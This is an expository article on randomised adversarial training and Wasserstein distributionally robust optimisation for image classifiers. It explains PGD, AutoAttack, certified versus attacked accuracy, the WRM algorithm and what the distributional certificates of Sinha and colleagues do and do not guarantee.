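# Randomised adversarial training and certified distributional robustness: what the guarantees cover

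## Adversarial examples and what a robustness guarantee has to state

Adversarial training trains machine-learning models to be harder to fool. At each step, it alters the inputs to make the model fail, then adjusts the model to get the altered inputs right. Randomised versions add noise to the inputs, the alterations, the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or the choice among several models. A related method, distributionally robust optimisation, aims for good average performance on every data distribution close to the one that produced the training data. For some models it also yields a certificate, which is a proved limit on how bad that average performance can get.

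Both methods respond to a weakness that *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) brought to wide attention. A carefully chosen but imperceptible change to a test image could switch a network's prediction almost at will, and many of the altered images also fooled networks with different layers or training data. The paper named such inputs adversarial examples. For example, a network may label a photograph of a panda correctly, then mislabel it after someone shifts the pixel values by amounts no viewer would notice. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that linear classifiers have the same weakness. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reports that most convolutional networks are still vulnerable.

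### How large a change, and what counts as failure

"Imperceptible" is hard to define mathematically, so researchers instead use a perturbation set, which contains the alterations they assume an attacker can make to one input. For images, the set usually contains every alteration δ whose norm is at most some radius ε. The image x is a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and δ is a list of changes to those values. The ℓ2 norm of δ is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change.

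The choice of norm matters because different norms allow different changes to an image. RobustBench is a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, including models for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and 20 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The ℓ∞ rule lets an attacker change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 of the 256 brightness steps. Changing every value by that much gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 radius. The ℓ2 rule lets an attacker change a single value by half its full range, which the ℓ∞ rule forbids, so neither set of allowed changes contains the other. Both also exclude some changes that a person would barely notice, such as a rotation by a few degrees, because these change many pixel values by a lot.

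Failure can also be measured in two ways, by classification error or by loss. A classification error occurs when the top-scoring class is wrong. The loss is a graded penalty, commonly cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right class. If an alteration pushes that probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51 and the prediction stays correct. With ten classes, a probability of 0.3 can still be the highest, so even a loss of 1.2 need not mean an error. Training uses the loss because it changes smoothly with the weights, but users mostly care about errors.

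### Adversarial training and the search for the worst alteration

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. With θ for the weights, y for the right label, S for the perturbation set, L for the loss and E for the average over the data, the problem is

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ; x + δ, y) ].

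In the inner maximum, an attacker looks for the allowed alteration that most increases the loss on a given input, while in the outer minimum the trainer chooses weights that keep the loss low even under that alteration. If the inner maximum is small enough on some input, the model is guaranteed to withstand every allowed alteration of that input, because the loss is small for all of them.

Computing the inner maximum is the hard part. The usual approximation is projected gradient ascent, which the literature calls PGD, for projected gradient descent, since climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. It starts from the image or from a random point in the perturbation set and repeats

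x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign(gradient of L with respect to x_old) ).

The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value raises the loss. The sign rule, which suits the ℓ∞ norm, moves each value in that direction by the same step α. The projection Π then brings the result back into the allowed set, which for the ℓ∞ norm means clipping each value to within ε of the original. After several such steps, the training procedure updates the weights on the altered image as it would on an ordinary one.

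PGD is not guaranteed to find the alteration with the highest loss, so adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that other attacks relying only on gradients would not do much better, but granted that isolated points with much higher loss could exist. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) proved in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* that finding the worst alteration is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. ReLUs are common units that pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise.

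A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed one does not rule out the alterations it did not try. Many defences have looked strong until somebody attacked them properly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at one conference and found that seven owed their apparent strength to gradients that were useless to the attacker. Their adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of each defence, broke six of the seven completely and the other in part. They point out that an attacker needs only one way through, whereas "a defender must show no attack can succeed".

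An attack can fail because of the loss it uses. Multiplying all of a classifier's raw class scores by the same positive constant changes the cross-entropy loss but not the classifier's decision, and when the scores are large enough, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, found this problem in a CIFAR-10 model that Atzmon and colleagues had published in 2019. An attack on the cross-entropy loss reduced the model's accuracy only from 81.30% on unaltered images to 79.67%. Other attacks within the same perturbation set reduced it to about 40%, and dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make the cross-entropy attack far more effective.

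Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and counts the model as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are PGD variants that set their own step size, another looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and the last searches at random without gradients. On 49 models with no randomness at prediction, AutoAttack gave lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, and the gap was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. Adversarially trained models lost comparatively little accuracy. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues went from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, while one defence for handwritten digits fell from 64.25% to zero. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and it has become the usual benchmark. Because it only searches for adversarial examples, a defence can pass it and still fail against a later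 attack.

### Certified, true and attacked accuracy

Three figures describe how a model fares on a set of test inputs. Attacked accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a particular attack. True worst-case accuracy is the share for which no allowed alteration causes an error, whether or not anyone can prove it. Certified accuracy is the share that the model classifies correctly and that also have a pointwise certificate, a proof that no allowed alteration changes the prediction on that input. For the same model, test inputs and perturbation set,

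certified accuracy ≤ true worst-case accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy.

The left-hand inequality holds because a valid proof cannot cover an input that has an adversarial example. The right-hand one holds because an attack can succeed only where an adversarial example exists or the model was already wrong.

In a hypothetical test on ten images, the model misclassifies image 10 even when it is unaltered. An attack finds adversarial examples for images 7, 8 and 9, so attacked accuracy is 60%. A certification method proves images 1 to 4 safe, so certified accuracy is 40%. Both the attack and the proof fail on images 5 and 6. If image 5 is in fact safe and image 6 has an adversarial example the attack missed, true robust accuracy is 50%. A stronger attack could lower attacked accuracy to 50%, and a sharper proof could raise certified accuracy to 50%, without any change in the model's robustness.

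For small networks one can close the bracket completely. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encoded each ReLU as a switch with two positions and had a solver search the possible combinations until it either produced an adversarial example or proved that none existed. They did this for four networks of the same design, each trained for a different ℓ∞ radius, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Converted from error rates to accuracies, their results are:

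| Radius ε | Unaltered images | Certified by an earlier method | True worst case | After PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 94.18% | 95.62% | 95.89% |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 82.50% | 89.32% | 90.46% |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 64.97% | 74.21% | 77.30% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 37.51% | 51.02% | 60.78% |

At the smallest radius, PGD came within 0.3 points of the exact value. At the largest, it missed adversarial examples for nearly one image in ten, and the older certificate overstated the number of vulnerable images by even more. These results are for small networks on an easy task. For most models of practical size, nobody can compute the exact values in the middle column, so only the outer two columns are available.

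Readers can easily overlook the condition that all three figures use the same perturbation set. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a CIFAR-10 model with 70.6% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and 68.8% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of radius 2/255. The certified figure can be higher than the attacked one because an ℓ∞ change of 2/255 can have an ℓ2 length of about 111/255, far outside the certified radius.

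### Noise in training and noise at prediction

So far we have assumed that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. This still holds when noise is used only during training, because the finished model is a fixed function. The bracket therefore applies unchanged.

If a model still uses random noise at prediction time, an accuracy figure has to specify whether it measures single predictions or a majority vote over many draws of the noise. For example, when the model labels an altered image correctly in 70% of draws, a single prediction is wrong 30% of the time, but the majority vote is almost always right. Randomised smoothing takes the vote and derives a pointwise certificate from it. The noise also affects how the model can be attacked. Athalye and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the distribution of the noise but not the particular draw. Because the gradient from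 a single draw can be misleading, this attacker averages gradients over many draws.

Averaging gradients over a defence's randomness can greatly lower the accuracy an evaluator measures. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step, and in all nine of their evaluations of randomised defences they measured lower accuracy than the published figure, in one case 26.3% instead of 52.8%. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that defences which inject noise into the network often owe most of their apparent robustness to gradient obfuscation, and that the five usual warning signs do not reliably reveal it.

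### The questions a guarantee must answer

Security researchers call the assumptions behind a robustness claim its threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because no experiment could contradict a claim made without one. A proved guarantee also needs a threat model, and six questions cover most of the ways to misread such a guarantee.

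1. Which alterations does it cover? The answer is a norm and a radius, or some other precise description of the set.
2. Which inputs, or which data distribution? Certificates for 10,000 test images do not extend to the next image until someone runs the procedure on it. A statement about a whole distribution does reach unseen inputs, provided that they come from that distribution or from one the guarantee includes.
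3. Does it limit the loss or the error? A bound on loss needs a further step before it implies anything about wrong answers.
4. Does it hold for each input or on average? Sinha and colleagues bound the average loss over a Wasserstein ball, meaning all distributions within a fixed average cost of moving the data. Such a bound can hold while the model fails badly on particular inputs.
5. With what probability? A finite sample stands in for the full data distribution, and certificates from randomised smoothing rest on a finite number of noise draws, so both kinds of statement carry a small chance of being false.
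6. Under what conditions on the model? Tjeng and colleagues need a network made of piecewise-linear parts, such as ReLUs. Sinha and colleagues need a loss that varies smoothly with the input, which rules ReLUs out, and they recommend smoother units in their place.

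## Training against the worst nearby distribution

Ordinary adversarial training gives the attacker the same small allowance on every input. Sinha and colleagues consider an attacker who picks a whole data distribution P, close to the distribution P0 that produced the data, so as to make the average loss as high as possible. The trainer then solves

min over θ of [ sup over P with W(P, P0) ≤ ρ of E_P[ loss(θ; Z) ] ].

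Here Z is a data point (an input with its label), and E_P is the average over P. The symbol sup means the largest value, or the limit if no P attains it. The Wasserstein ball around P0 is the set of all P whose Wasserstein distance W from P0 is at most the budget ρ.

### The price of moving a distribution

Think of a distribution as mass placed on points. A coupling of P0 and P is a plan for moving the mass of P0 until it forms P. Formally, it is a joint distribution over pairs (z0, z) in which the starting points z0 follow P0 and the destinations z follow P. The transport cost c(z, z0) is the price of carrying one unit of mass from z0 to z, and it is zero when z = z0. The Wasserstein distance is the average price of the cheapest plan:

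W(P, P0) = inf over couplings of E[ c(Z, Z0) ].

Suppose that P0 has half its mass at 0 and half at 1, while P has half at 1 and half at 2. One plan for turning P0 into P moves all the mass one step to the right. If we measure plans by the average squared distance the mass moves, this plan gives 1. Another plan leaves the mass at 1 in place and moves the mass at 0 to 2, which gives half of 2², or 2. The distance between P0 and P is the smallest value any plan can give, which is 1. If we didn't square the distances, both plans would give 1. Squaring makes one long move count more than two short moves that cover the same total distance.

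The penalty on a change can also be infinite, which rules that change out. Sinha and colleagues set an infinite penalty on changing labels, so the attacker can alter only the inputs. Doing the same for changes outside a small patch of an image would confine the attacker to that patch.

Other measures of closeness, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compare the probabilities that two distributions give to the same points. Around a fixed set of training images, they let an attacker change how often each image appears, but not alter the images themselves. Birrell and Shen (2026) point out in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* that this makes these measures unsuitable on their own for adversarial examples. A Wasserstein ball also contains distributions over altered images.

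### A limit on every input or on the average

Many papers use the p-Wasserstein distance W_p, which minimises the average p-th power of the distance moved over all transport plans and then takes the p-th root. The root turns the result back into a length, so limiting the minimum average squared distance to ρ is the same as requiring W_2 ≤ √ρ. Larger values of p give long moves more weight. At p = ∞ only the longest move counts, and W∞ is the shortest that any plan can make that move.

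A W∞ ball of radius ε lets the attacker move every input by at most ε. Moving one input doesn't reduce how far another can move, so the attacker can pick the worst alteration for each input separately. The worst average loss in the ball is then the average of the per-input worst losses, which is exactly what ordinary adversarial training tries to minimise. Birrell and Shen express the same limit as a penalty that is zero up to a distance δ and infinite beyond it. Moving even one input further than δ makes the average penalty infinite, which exceeds any finite limit on that average.

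A Wasserstein ball of finite order limits only the average movement across the data, not how far any one image moves. With 100 images and a limit of ρ = 0.25 on the average squared distance, the attacker can move every image by 0.5, 25 images by 1, or a single image by 5, since each gives an average of 0.25. The attacker can also split one image's probability mass, moving a small part of it very far and leaving the rest in place.

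Moving every input by at most √ρ stays within the budget, so the worst average loss in the ball is at least as high as the worst average loss under a per-input limit of √ρ. Any upper bound for the ball therefore also holds against the per-input attacker. The bound may be loose for that attacker, since it also covers cases where a few inputs move a long way.

Some newer training methods fall between these two approaches. Birrell and Shen analyse penalties that are zero for changes up to size δ and then rise gradually, so that an input is changed by more than δ only if a slightly larger change is especially damaging. They cite earlier experiments in which softening the limit this way improved robustness, and giving more weight to the hardest examples improved it further.

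### From a search over distributions to a search over points

No computer can try every distribution in a Wasserstein ball. Duality replaces this search with a single number γ and a separate search for each data point. Sinha and colleagues take the result from Blanchet and Murthy and give their own proof for convex prices. For any ρ > 0,

sup over P with W(P, P0) ≤ ρ of E_P[ loss(Z) ] = inf over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_P0[ φγ(Z0) ] },

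where

φγ(z0) = sup over z of { loss(z) − γ c(z, z0) }.

The robust surrogate φγ is the maximum, over all points the attacker can move z0 to, of the loss at that point minus γ times the transport cost of the move.

The derivation starts by turning the budget into a charge. Charge the attacker γ·W(P, P0) for choosing P, and hand over a lump sum of γρ in compensation. Inside the ball, the lump sum always covers the charge, so

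E_P[ loss(Z) ] ≤ E_P[ loss(Z) ] − γ W(P, P0) + γρ.

If we now drop the limit on W and let the attacker choose any distribution at all, the right-hand side can only get larger. The worst loss in the ball is therefore at most

γρ + sup over all P of { E_P[ loss(Z) ] − γ W(P, P0) }.

Next, write W as the cost of the cheapest plan. An attacker who pays for transport will always use the cheapest plan, so choosing P and then a plan amounts to choosing a plan straight away. The supremum becomes

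sup over plans starting from P0 of E[ loss(Z) − γ c(Z, Z0) ].

Such a plan must start from P0, but the mass can end up anywhere. The attacker can therefore send each z0 independently to the z with the highest value of loss(z) − γ c(z, z0). That highest value is φγ(z0), and its average is E_P0[φγ(Z0)]. If no z attains it, the attacker can still get arbitrarily close.

So γρ + E_P0[φγ(Z0)] is an upper bound on the worst loss for every γ ≥ 0, and minimising over γ gives the smallest such bound. This smallest bound equals the worst loss by a standard theorem of convex optimisation, which applies because the average loss is linear in P, the Wasserstein distance is convex in P, and P0 lies strictly inside the ball, since its distance from itself is zero. The loss can be arbitrarily nonlinear in the input, because the theorem only requires the average loss to be linear in P.

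A one-dimensional case shows all the parts at work. Let the loss be 2z, the price the squared distance and ρ = 0.25. To find φγ, maximise 2z − γ(z − z0)². Setting the derivative to zero gives z = z0 + 1/γ, so the attacker moves every point to the right by 1/γ, and

φγ(z0) = 2z0 + 2/γ − 1/γ = 2z0 + 1/γ.

The upper bound is then the original average loss plus 0.25γ + 1/γ. The added part is smallest at γ = 2, where it equals 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. At that γ, the attack moves every point by 0.5. This uses the whole budget, since 0.5² = 0.25, and raises the loss by 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the attack reaches the bound. With γ = 1 or γ = 4, the added part would be 1.25, which gives a valid but looser bound.

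### Models for which the worst case has a formula

In that example every point moves equally far because the loss has the same slope everywhere, so a limit on each point would give the same answer as a limit on the average. The two limits give different answers in linear regression, which predicts a number y as a sum of the inputs weighted by coefficients β and uses squared error as its loss. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) solves the attacker's problem for every p from 2 to ∞.

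Let r_i be the size of the error on training example i, and let b be the most that an input change of length 1 can shift the prediction. If the attacker moves example i by t_i in the worst direction, its error grows to r_i + t_i b. For a W_p ball of radius δ around n training examples, Stefansson and colleagues prove that the worst average loss is the largest value of

(1/n) Σ (r_i + t_i b)²  subject to  (1/n) Σ t_i^p ≤ δ^p.

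At p = ∞ every t_i can rise to δ, and the formula is the one for adversarial training with a fixed radius. For finite p the attacker can shift allowance from one example to another. With p = 2 the answer has a closed form,

(R + δb)²,

where R is the root mean square of the errors r_i.

If two examples have errors 1 and 3, with b = 1 and δ = 0.5, the ordinary average loss is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. An attacker who may move each example by 0.5 raises it to (1.5² + 3.5²)/2 = 7.25. An attacker with the same limit on the root-mean-square move can raise it slightly more, to about 7.49, by moving the examples by about 0.22 and 0.67. The squared loss is steeper where the error is larger, so the same move raises the loss more there.

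Duality gives the same closed form. For a penalty coefficient γ above b², the surrogate for an example with error r is r²γ/(γ − b²). Averaging over the examples, adding γδ² and minimising over γ gives γ = b² + Rb/δ, and substituting this value gives (R + δb)². If γ is below b², the squared loss grows faster than the penalty and the surrogate is infinite.

Minimising (R + δb)² is the same as minimising R + δb, the root-mean-square error plus a penalty on the coefficients. When the ℓ∞ norm measures input changes, b is the sum of the absolute coefficients, and training against the worst nearby distribution is the same as the square-root Lasso, a regularisation method that statisticians already used to fit models with few non-zero coefficients. Stefansson and colleagues show that if δ is too large, the best choice is to set every coefficient to zero, so the model ignores its input.

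They exclude p below 2 because the worst-case loss is then infinite. If the attacker moves a share m of the probability mass by a distance D, the pth power of the Wasserstein distance grows like mD^p and the added loss grows like mD². For p below 2, the attacker can shrink m and raise D so that mD^p stays constant while the loss grows without limit. A Wasserstein ball is therefore useful only if D^p grows at least as fast as the loss.

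### The WRM algorithm

Neural networks have no such formula, and for them Sinha and colleagues give up on solving the problem for a chosen ρ. They fix γ and minimise the average surrogate E[φγ] over the weights. Their algorithm, WRM, repeats three steps:

1. Draw a training example z0.
2. Starting at z0, climb the penalised loss, loss(θ; z) − γ c(z, z0), by gradient ascent until it reaches a point ẑ near the top.
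3. Adjust the weights with an ordinary gradient step on the loss at ẑ.

The loop looks much like adversarial training with PGD, and the experiments used 15 climbing steps for both. PGD limits how far the altered input can move by projecting it into a ball of fixed radius, whereas WRM relies on the penalty. With a squared-distance penalty, the climb ends where the slope of the loss equals 2γ times the distance from z0, so inputs at which the loss is steep move further than inputs at which it is nearly flat. In the worked case above, a slope of 2 and γ = 2 gave a move of 2/(2 × 2) = 0.5.

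Step 3 treats ẑ as fixed, although changing the weights would also shift the best ẑ. This does no harm if ẑ is at the peak, because the penalised loss is flat there, so a small shift in ẑ barely changes the loss.

Sinha and colleagues report that a simple implementation of WRM took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about as long as other adversarial training procedures.

### Why the loss has to be smooth

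Gradient ascent finds the true maximum if the penalised loss has a single peak. To guarantee this, Sinha and colleagues assume that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most K times the distance moved, so the loss's upward curvature never exceeds K. The penalty subtracted from the loss is γ times a measure of how far the input has moved. If that measure has curvature of at least 1 in every direction and γ > K, the penalised loss curves downwards everywhere by at least γ − K. It is then strongly concave, so it has exactly one peak, and each step of gradient ascent closes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. For squared Euclidean distance, which has curvature 2, γ only has to exceed K/2.

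ReLU networks fail this condition because a kink has no finite curvature. Suppose the loss is a single ReLU applied to z and the penalty is γ times the squared distance from z0, with γ = 2 and z0 = −0.1. The gradient at z0 is zero, so gradient ascent stays there and gives a surrogate value of 0. The true maximum is across the kink at z = 0.15, where the penalised loss is 0.15 − 2 × 0.25² = 0.025. A larger γ shrinks the region to the left of the kink where this happens, but no finite γ removes it. Better step sizes will not solve the problem either, since finding worst-case input alterations for ReLU networks is NP-hard in general. Sinha and colleagues recommend smoother units, such as exponential linear units, which resemble ReLUs but bend gradually. Another option is to smooth a ReLU network by averaging its output over random noise, which a later section covers.

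When the condition holds, WRM converges at the same rate as ordinary training on a smooth non-convex loss, with the average squared gradient of the training objective shrinking in proportion to 1/√T after T steps. It ends near a stationary point, where small changes to the weights bring no improvement, but these need not be the best possible weights. Stopping each inner maximisation slightly short of the maximum adds a fixed error that more training steps do not remove. Both terms in the bound grow as γ falls towards K.

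In practice nobody knows K for a large network. Sinha and colleagues suggest an approximate check: computing the curvature at each training point. On handwritten digits, 98% of the training images passed at their main setting of γ, but more than 10% failed at half that value. They say that when γ is below the threshold, WRM becomes a heuristic like the other methods.

### What fixing γ gives up

A trainer who fixes ρ knows in advance how strong an attacker the model is up against. With γ fixed, the radius comes out of training as a result. It is the average price of the moves that the attacker makes,

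ρ̂ = average of c(ẑ, z0) over the training examples,

and it depends on the weights. In the worked case, γ = 2 went with ρ = 0.25 because the loss had slope 2. A steeper model with loss 4z would see every point move by 1 under the same γ, and its radius would be 1. As training flattens the loss around the data, the attacker finds less to gain and moves less, so ρ̂ can shrink while γ stays the same. Two models trained with one γ may therefore have faced quite different attackers. To compare WRM with PGD training, Sinha and colleagues first had to train a WRM model, measure ρ̂ and then set the other method's radius to √ρ̂.

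The trainer also cannot choose a large radius. The guarantee needs a high γ, which penalises movement heavily and so keeps ρ̂ small. Sinha and colleagues therefore claim efficient guarantees only for small to moderate robustness.

For some problems, penalising the size of the attack is more convenient than fixing its radius. In one experiment, a controller was trained to balance a pole on a cart while an attacker nudged the simulated next state towards a worse outcome at each step. The radius of such an attack changes with the controller's behaviour, so there was no natural fixed radius to set for a competing method, and the robust controller was compared only with an ordinarily trained one. With gravity five times stronger than in training, the ordinary controller kept the pole up for an average of 190 steps out of a possible 400, and the robust one for 398.5.

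### Better searches for the worst distribution

Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, argue that the condition on γ is self-defeating for realistic networks. They note that computing exactly how fast a network's output can change is NP-hard, and that the available upper bounds are loose, reaching the order of a million for standard image classifiers. Bounding the curvature, they add, is generally no easier and often harder. A γ large enough to be safe by such a bound would let altered inputs move almost no distance from their originals, leaving little more than ordinary training. The curvature that a climb actually meets may be far lower than the bounds, as the check on handwritten digits suggests, but that check covers only the training points and does not prove that the whole path of the climb has a single peak.

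They therefore accept a small γ and many peaks, and look for a better way to search. They start from cyclical monotonicity, the property that reshuffling an optimal attack's destinations among the points cannot lower its transport cost. Suppose that an attack sends a point at 0 to 2 and leaves a point at 1 where it is. Sending 0 to 1 and 1 to 2 produces the same altered points, and hence the same losses, at half the squared-distance cost, so the first attack cannot be optimal. An attack's Monge gap is the difference between its transport cost and the lowest cost that any reshuffling achieves. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that the attack falls short of the optimum by at least γ times that gap.

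Climbing separately from each example, as WRM does, can violate this property once the inputs have two dimensions. In their example, the point at (−1, 1) climbs to a peak at about (2.17, 1.98) and the point at (1, −1) climbs to one at about (−3.96, −2.00), so each ends up on the other's side. Swapping the two destinations would cut the total squared distance from about 36.6 to 28.0.

One of their remedies, multi-start particle ascent, compares all the candidates in a training batch and assigns each example the one that gives it the highest penalised loss. Several examples may receive the same candidate. The method then takes ascent steps for each example from its assigned candidate and repeats the cycle. With a large enough batch, this finds a nearly optimal attack with high probability for any γ > 0, but the required batch size grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. A CIFAR-10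 image has 3,072 dimensions, so the theorem gives no assurance at any practical batch size. With a small batch, the method can do worse than running ascent separately for each example, because it may replace a good starting point with a poor one.

The other remedy trains a second network to generate the attacks for all images at once. This network maps each image to the gradient of a convex function at that image, and any such map is cyclically monotone. In one dimension, this is because the slope of a convex function never decreases, so the map can't reverse the order of two points. An optimal attack must be cyclically monotone, but this is far from sufficient, since leaving every image unchanged also satisfies the condition.

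They tested both on CIFAR-10 with attacks of ℓ2 radius 0.5. All figures except the times are accuracies.

| Training method | Unaltered images | After PGD | After AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.12% | 14.76% | 0.20% | not given |
| Adversarial, fixed radius | 90.05% | 53.37% | 50.26% | 659 s |
| Separate climbs, as in WRM | 90.08% | 52.41% | 48.86% | 1,320 s |
| Attacker network, unconstrained | 89.46% | 50.34% | 44.27% | 11,051 s |
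| Multi-start particle ascent | 91.39% | 55.31% | 54.47% | 3,612 s |
| Attacker network, convex | 91.41% | 58.11% | 57.71% | 4,037 s |

Training against the convex attacker network raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 7.45 points compared with fixed-radius adversarial training, and also raised accuracy on unaltered images, but took about six times as long. The unconstrained network did worse than separate climbs, which suggests that the gain comes from the constraint rather than from using a network. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues write that only fixed-radius training is faster than their convex network, but in their timings separate climbs and multi-start ascent are faster too. They left out the additional regularisation that leading robust models use, so the results compare ways of searching for the worst distribution but do not show how the methods would rank among the strongest defences.

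The Monge gap explains only part of the pattern. The two new methods were the most robust and had the smallest gaps, which fits the theory. But an earlier method that draws altered images at random had the largest gap in the experiment and still achieved the third-best result under AutoAttack, 50.37%.

The PGD and AutoAttack results for the convex network differ by only 0.4 points, which makes it less likely that the attacks are missing adversarial examples because the gradients are useless. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues write that this agreement "certifies" a genuine gain, but no number of failed attacks can do that. A better search doesn't provide a distributional certificate either. The penalised loss at any point the search reaches is at most φγ, and an upper bound on the worst loss requires the true φγ or a value above it. Nobody has shown that the search finds the true φγ for these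 networks at the values of γ that make the attacker strong.

The same experiments also tested shifts that no attacker had designed. On CIFAR-10 images with added blur, noise or weather effects, multi-start ascent averaged 83.23% accuracy and the convex network 82.77%, against 81.92% for ordinary training. But on two sets of newly collected photographs of the same ten classes, ordinary training remained ahead, with 87.12% and 83.14% against 82.56% and 80.12% for the convex network. A Wasserstein ball in pixel space covers small changes to the training images, and a new photograph is far from all of them even when it shows the same kind of object.

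## What the distributional certificate proves about unseen data

During training, one can average the robust surrogate φγ only over the examples at hand. A guarantee about future inputs has to concern P0, the unknown distribution behind those examples. Sinha and colleagues bridge the gap with a theorem whose main assumption is that the loss stays between −M and M for all weights and inputs. Take n training examples Z_1, …, Z_n that come independently from P0. With probability at least 1 − e^(−t), the following holds for all weights θ, budgets ρ ≥ 0 and penalties γ ≥ 0 at once:

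sup over P with W(P, P0) ≤ ρ of E_P[ loss(θ; Z) ] ≤ γρ + (1/n) Σ φγ(θ; Z_i) + e_n(t).

The left-hand side is the highest average loss over all distributions in the Wasserstein ball around P0. On the right, γρ is the penalty γ times the budget ρ, and the sum is the average surrogate loss over the training examples. The last term, e_n(t), allows for an unrepresentative training set and shrinks as 1/√n.

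The theorem holds even when the loss is not smooth, so it covers ReLU networks too. But smoothness matters for computing φγ, which is needed to evaluate the right-hand side.

### From the training sample to P0

Duality holds around any distribution, so the ball can be centred at P0. This gives the bound γρ + E_P0[φγ], where only the expectation is unknown. The surrogate φγ lies in the same range as the loss, so its average over many independent examples from P0 is close to this expectation. The budget ρ does not add to the sampling error because it appears only in the known term γρ.

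The ball contains P0 itself, so the certificate applies to new inputs from the same source as well as to inputs from any shifted distribution within ρ of P0. The training data alone are not enough to determine whether a particular shifted distribution is that close.

The probability in the theorem is over the draw of the training set. With t = 3, the bound holds for at least 95% of possible training sets. Raising t to 13.8 cuts the chance of failure to one in a million but only about doubles the part of e_n(t) that depends on t.

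The expensive part of the error term comes from the words "for all weights". Training picks weights that make the training average low, and some of that success is luck that will not carry over to new data. The error term therefore has to cover every model that training might have picked. It does so through covering numbers. A covering number is the smallest number of models needed so that every model in the family has nearly the same loss, on every possible input, as one of them. For a family with k adjustable weights, Sinha and colleagues obtain

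e_n(t) = b1 √( k(LD + M0)/n ) + b2 (LD + M0) √( t/n ).

Here L bounds how fast the loss changes with the weights, D is the largest distance between two allowed settings of the weights, and M0 bounds the loss at one reference setting. The theorem leaves the constants b1 and b2 unspecified.

Suppose a small network has 100,000 weights, LD + M0 is 10 and b1 is 1. With the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the first part of e_n(t) is about 4.1. A model that ignores the image and gives each digit a probability of 0.1 has a cross-entropy loss of 2.3, so a certificate this loose would be useless. Reducing that part of e_n(t) to 0.1 would take 100 million images. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be too large for security-critical use and that covering numbers can become prohibitively large for deep networks.

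### Why the bound is tightest at the radius reached in training

For a fixed γ, the certificate without its error term is a straight line in ρ with slope γ. The worst loss around the training sample is a concave curve that never rises above this line. The two meet at ρ̂, the average transport cost of the attacks that maximise the penalised loss on the training examples. At that radius, the line's value, γρ̂ plus the average surrogate, equals the average loss on the altered examples.

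In the earlier one-dimensional example, where the loss is 2z and moving a point is penalised by squared distance, an attacker with budget ρ can raise the average loss by at most 2√ρ. The certificate at γ = 2 bounds this rise by 2ρ + 0.5. At ρ = 0.25 both equal 1. At ρ = 1 the bound is 2.5, although the attacker can achieve only 2, and at ρ = 0.04 the bound is 0.58, although the attacker can achieve only 0.4.

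The theorem holds for all values of γ, so one can choose a different γ for each radius. In this example, γ = 1 gives the exact answer at ρ = 1. But larger radii need smaller values of γ, and at those values gradient ascent on a neural network may no longer find φγ.

Sinha and colleagues also prove that ρ̂, the radius at which the certificate is tightest, generalises to new data. If the inputs are bounded, the loss is smooth and γ is above the curvature threshold, the gap between the attacks' average transport cost on the training set and their average over P0 shrinks at a rate of √(k/n), up to a logarithmic factor.

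### The experiments with WRM

In two experiments, Sinha and colleagues plotted the certificate against the worst-case loss on test data. One used artificial points in the plane, labelled by their distance from the origin, and a network with hidden layers of four and two exponential linear units. The other used MNIST and a network with three convolutional layers, with 8×8, 6×6 and 5×5 filters, followed by a fully connected layer. For MNIST they set γ to about 0.37, which is 0.04 times the average ℓ2 length of a training image.

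To trace the worst-case test loss, they attacked the test examples at a series of penalties and recorded the average transport cost and average loss at each one. The certificate bounded this loss from above in both experiments, and with the artificial data it was almost tight near ρ̂. But they left e_n(t) out of the plots, so the plotted curve is not the bound that the theorem proves. The plots still suggest that the surrogate's average differed little between training and test data, and hence that the real sampling error was far smaller than the theorem has to allow for.

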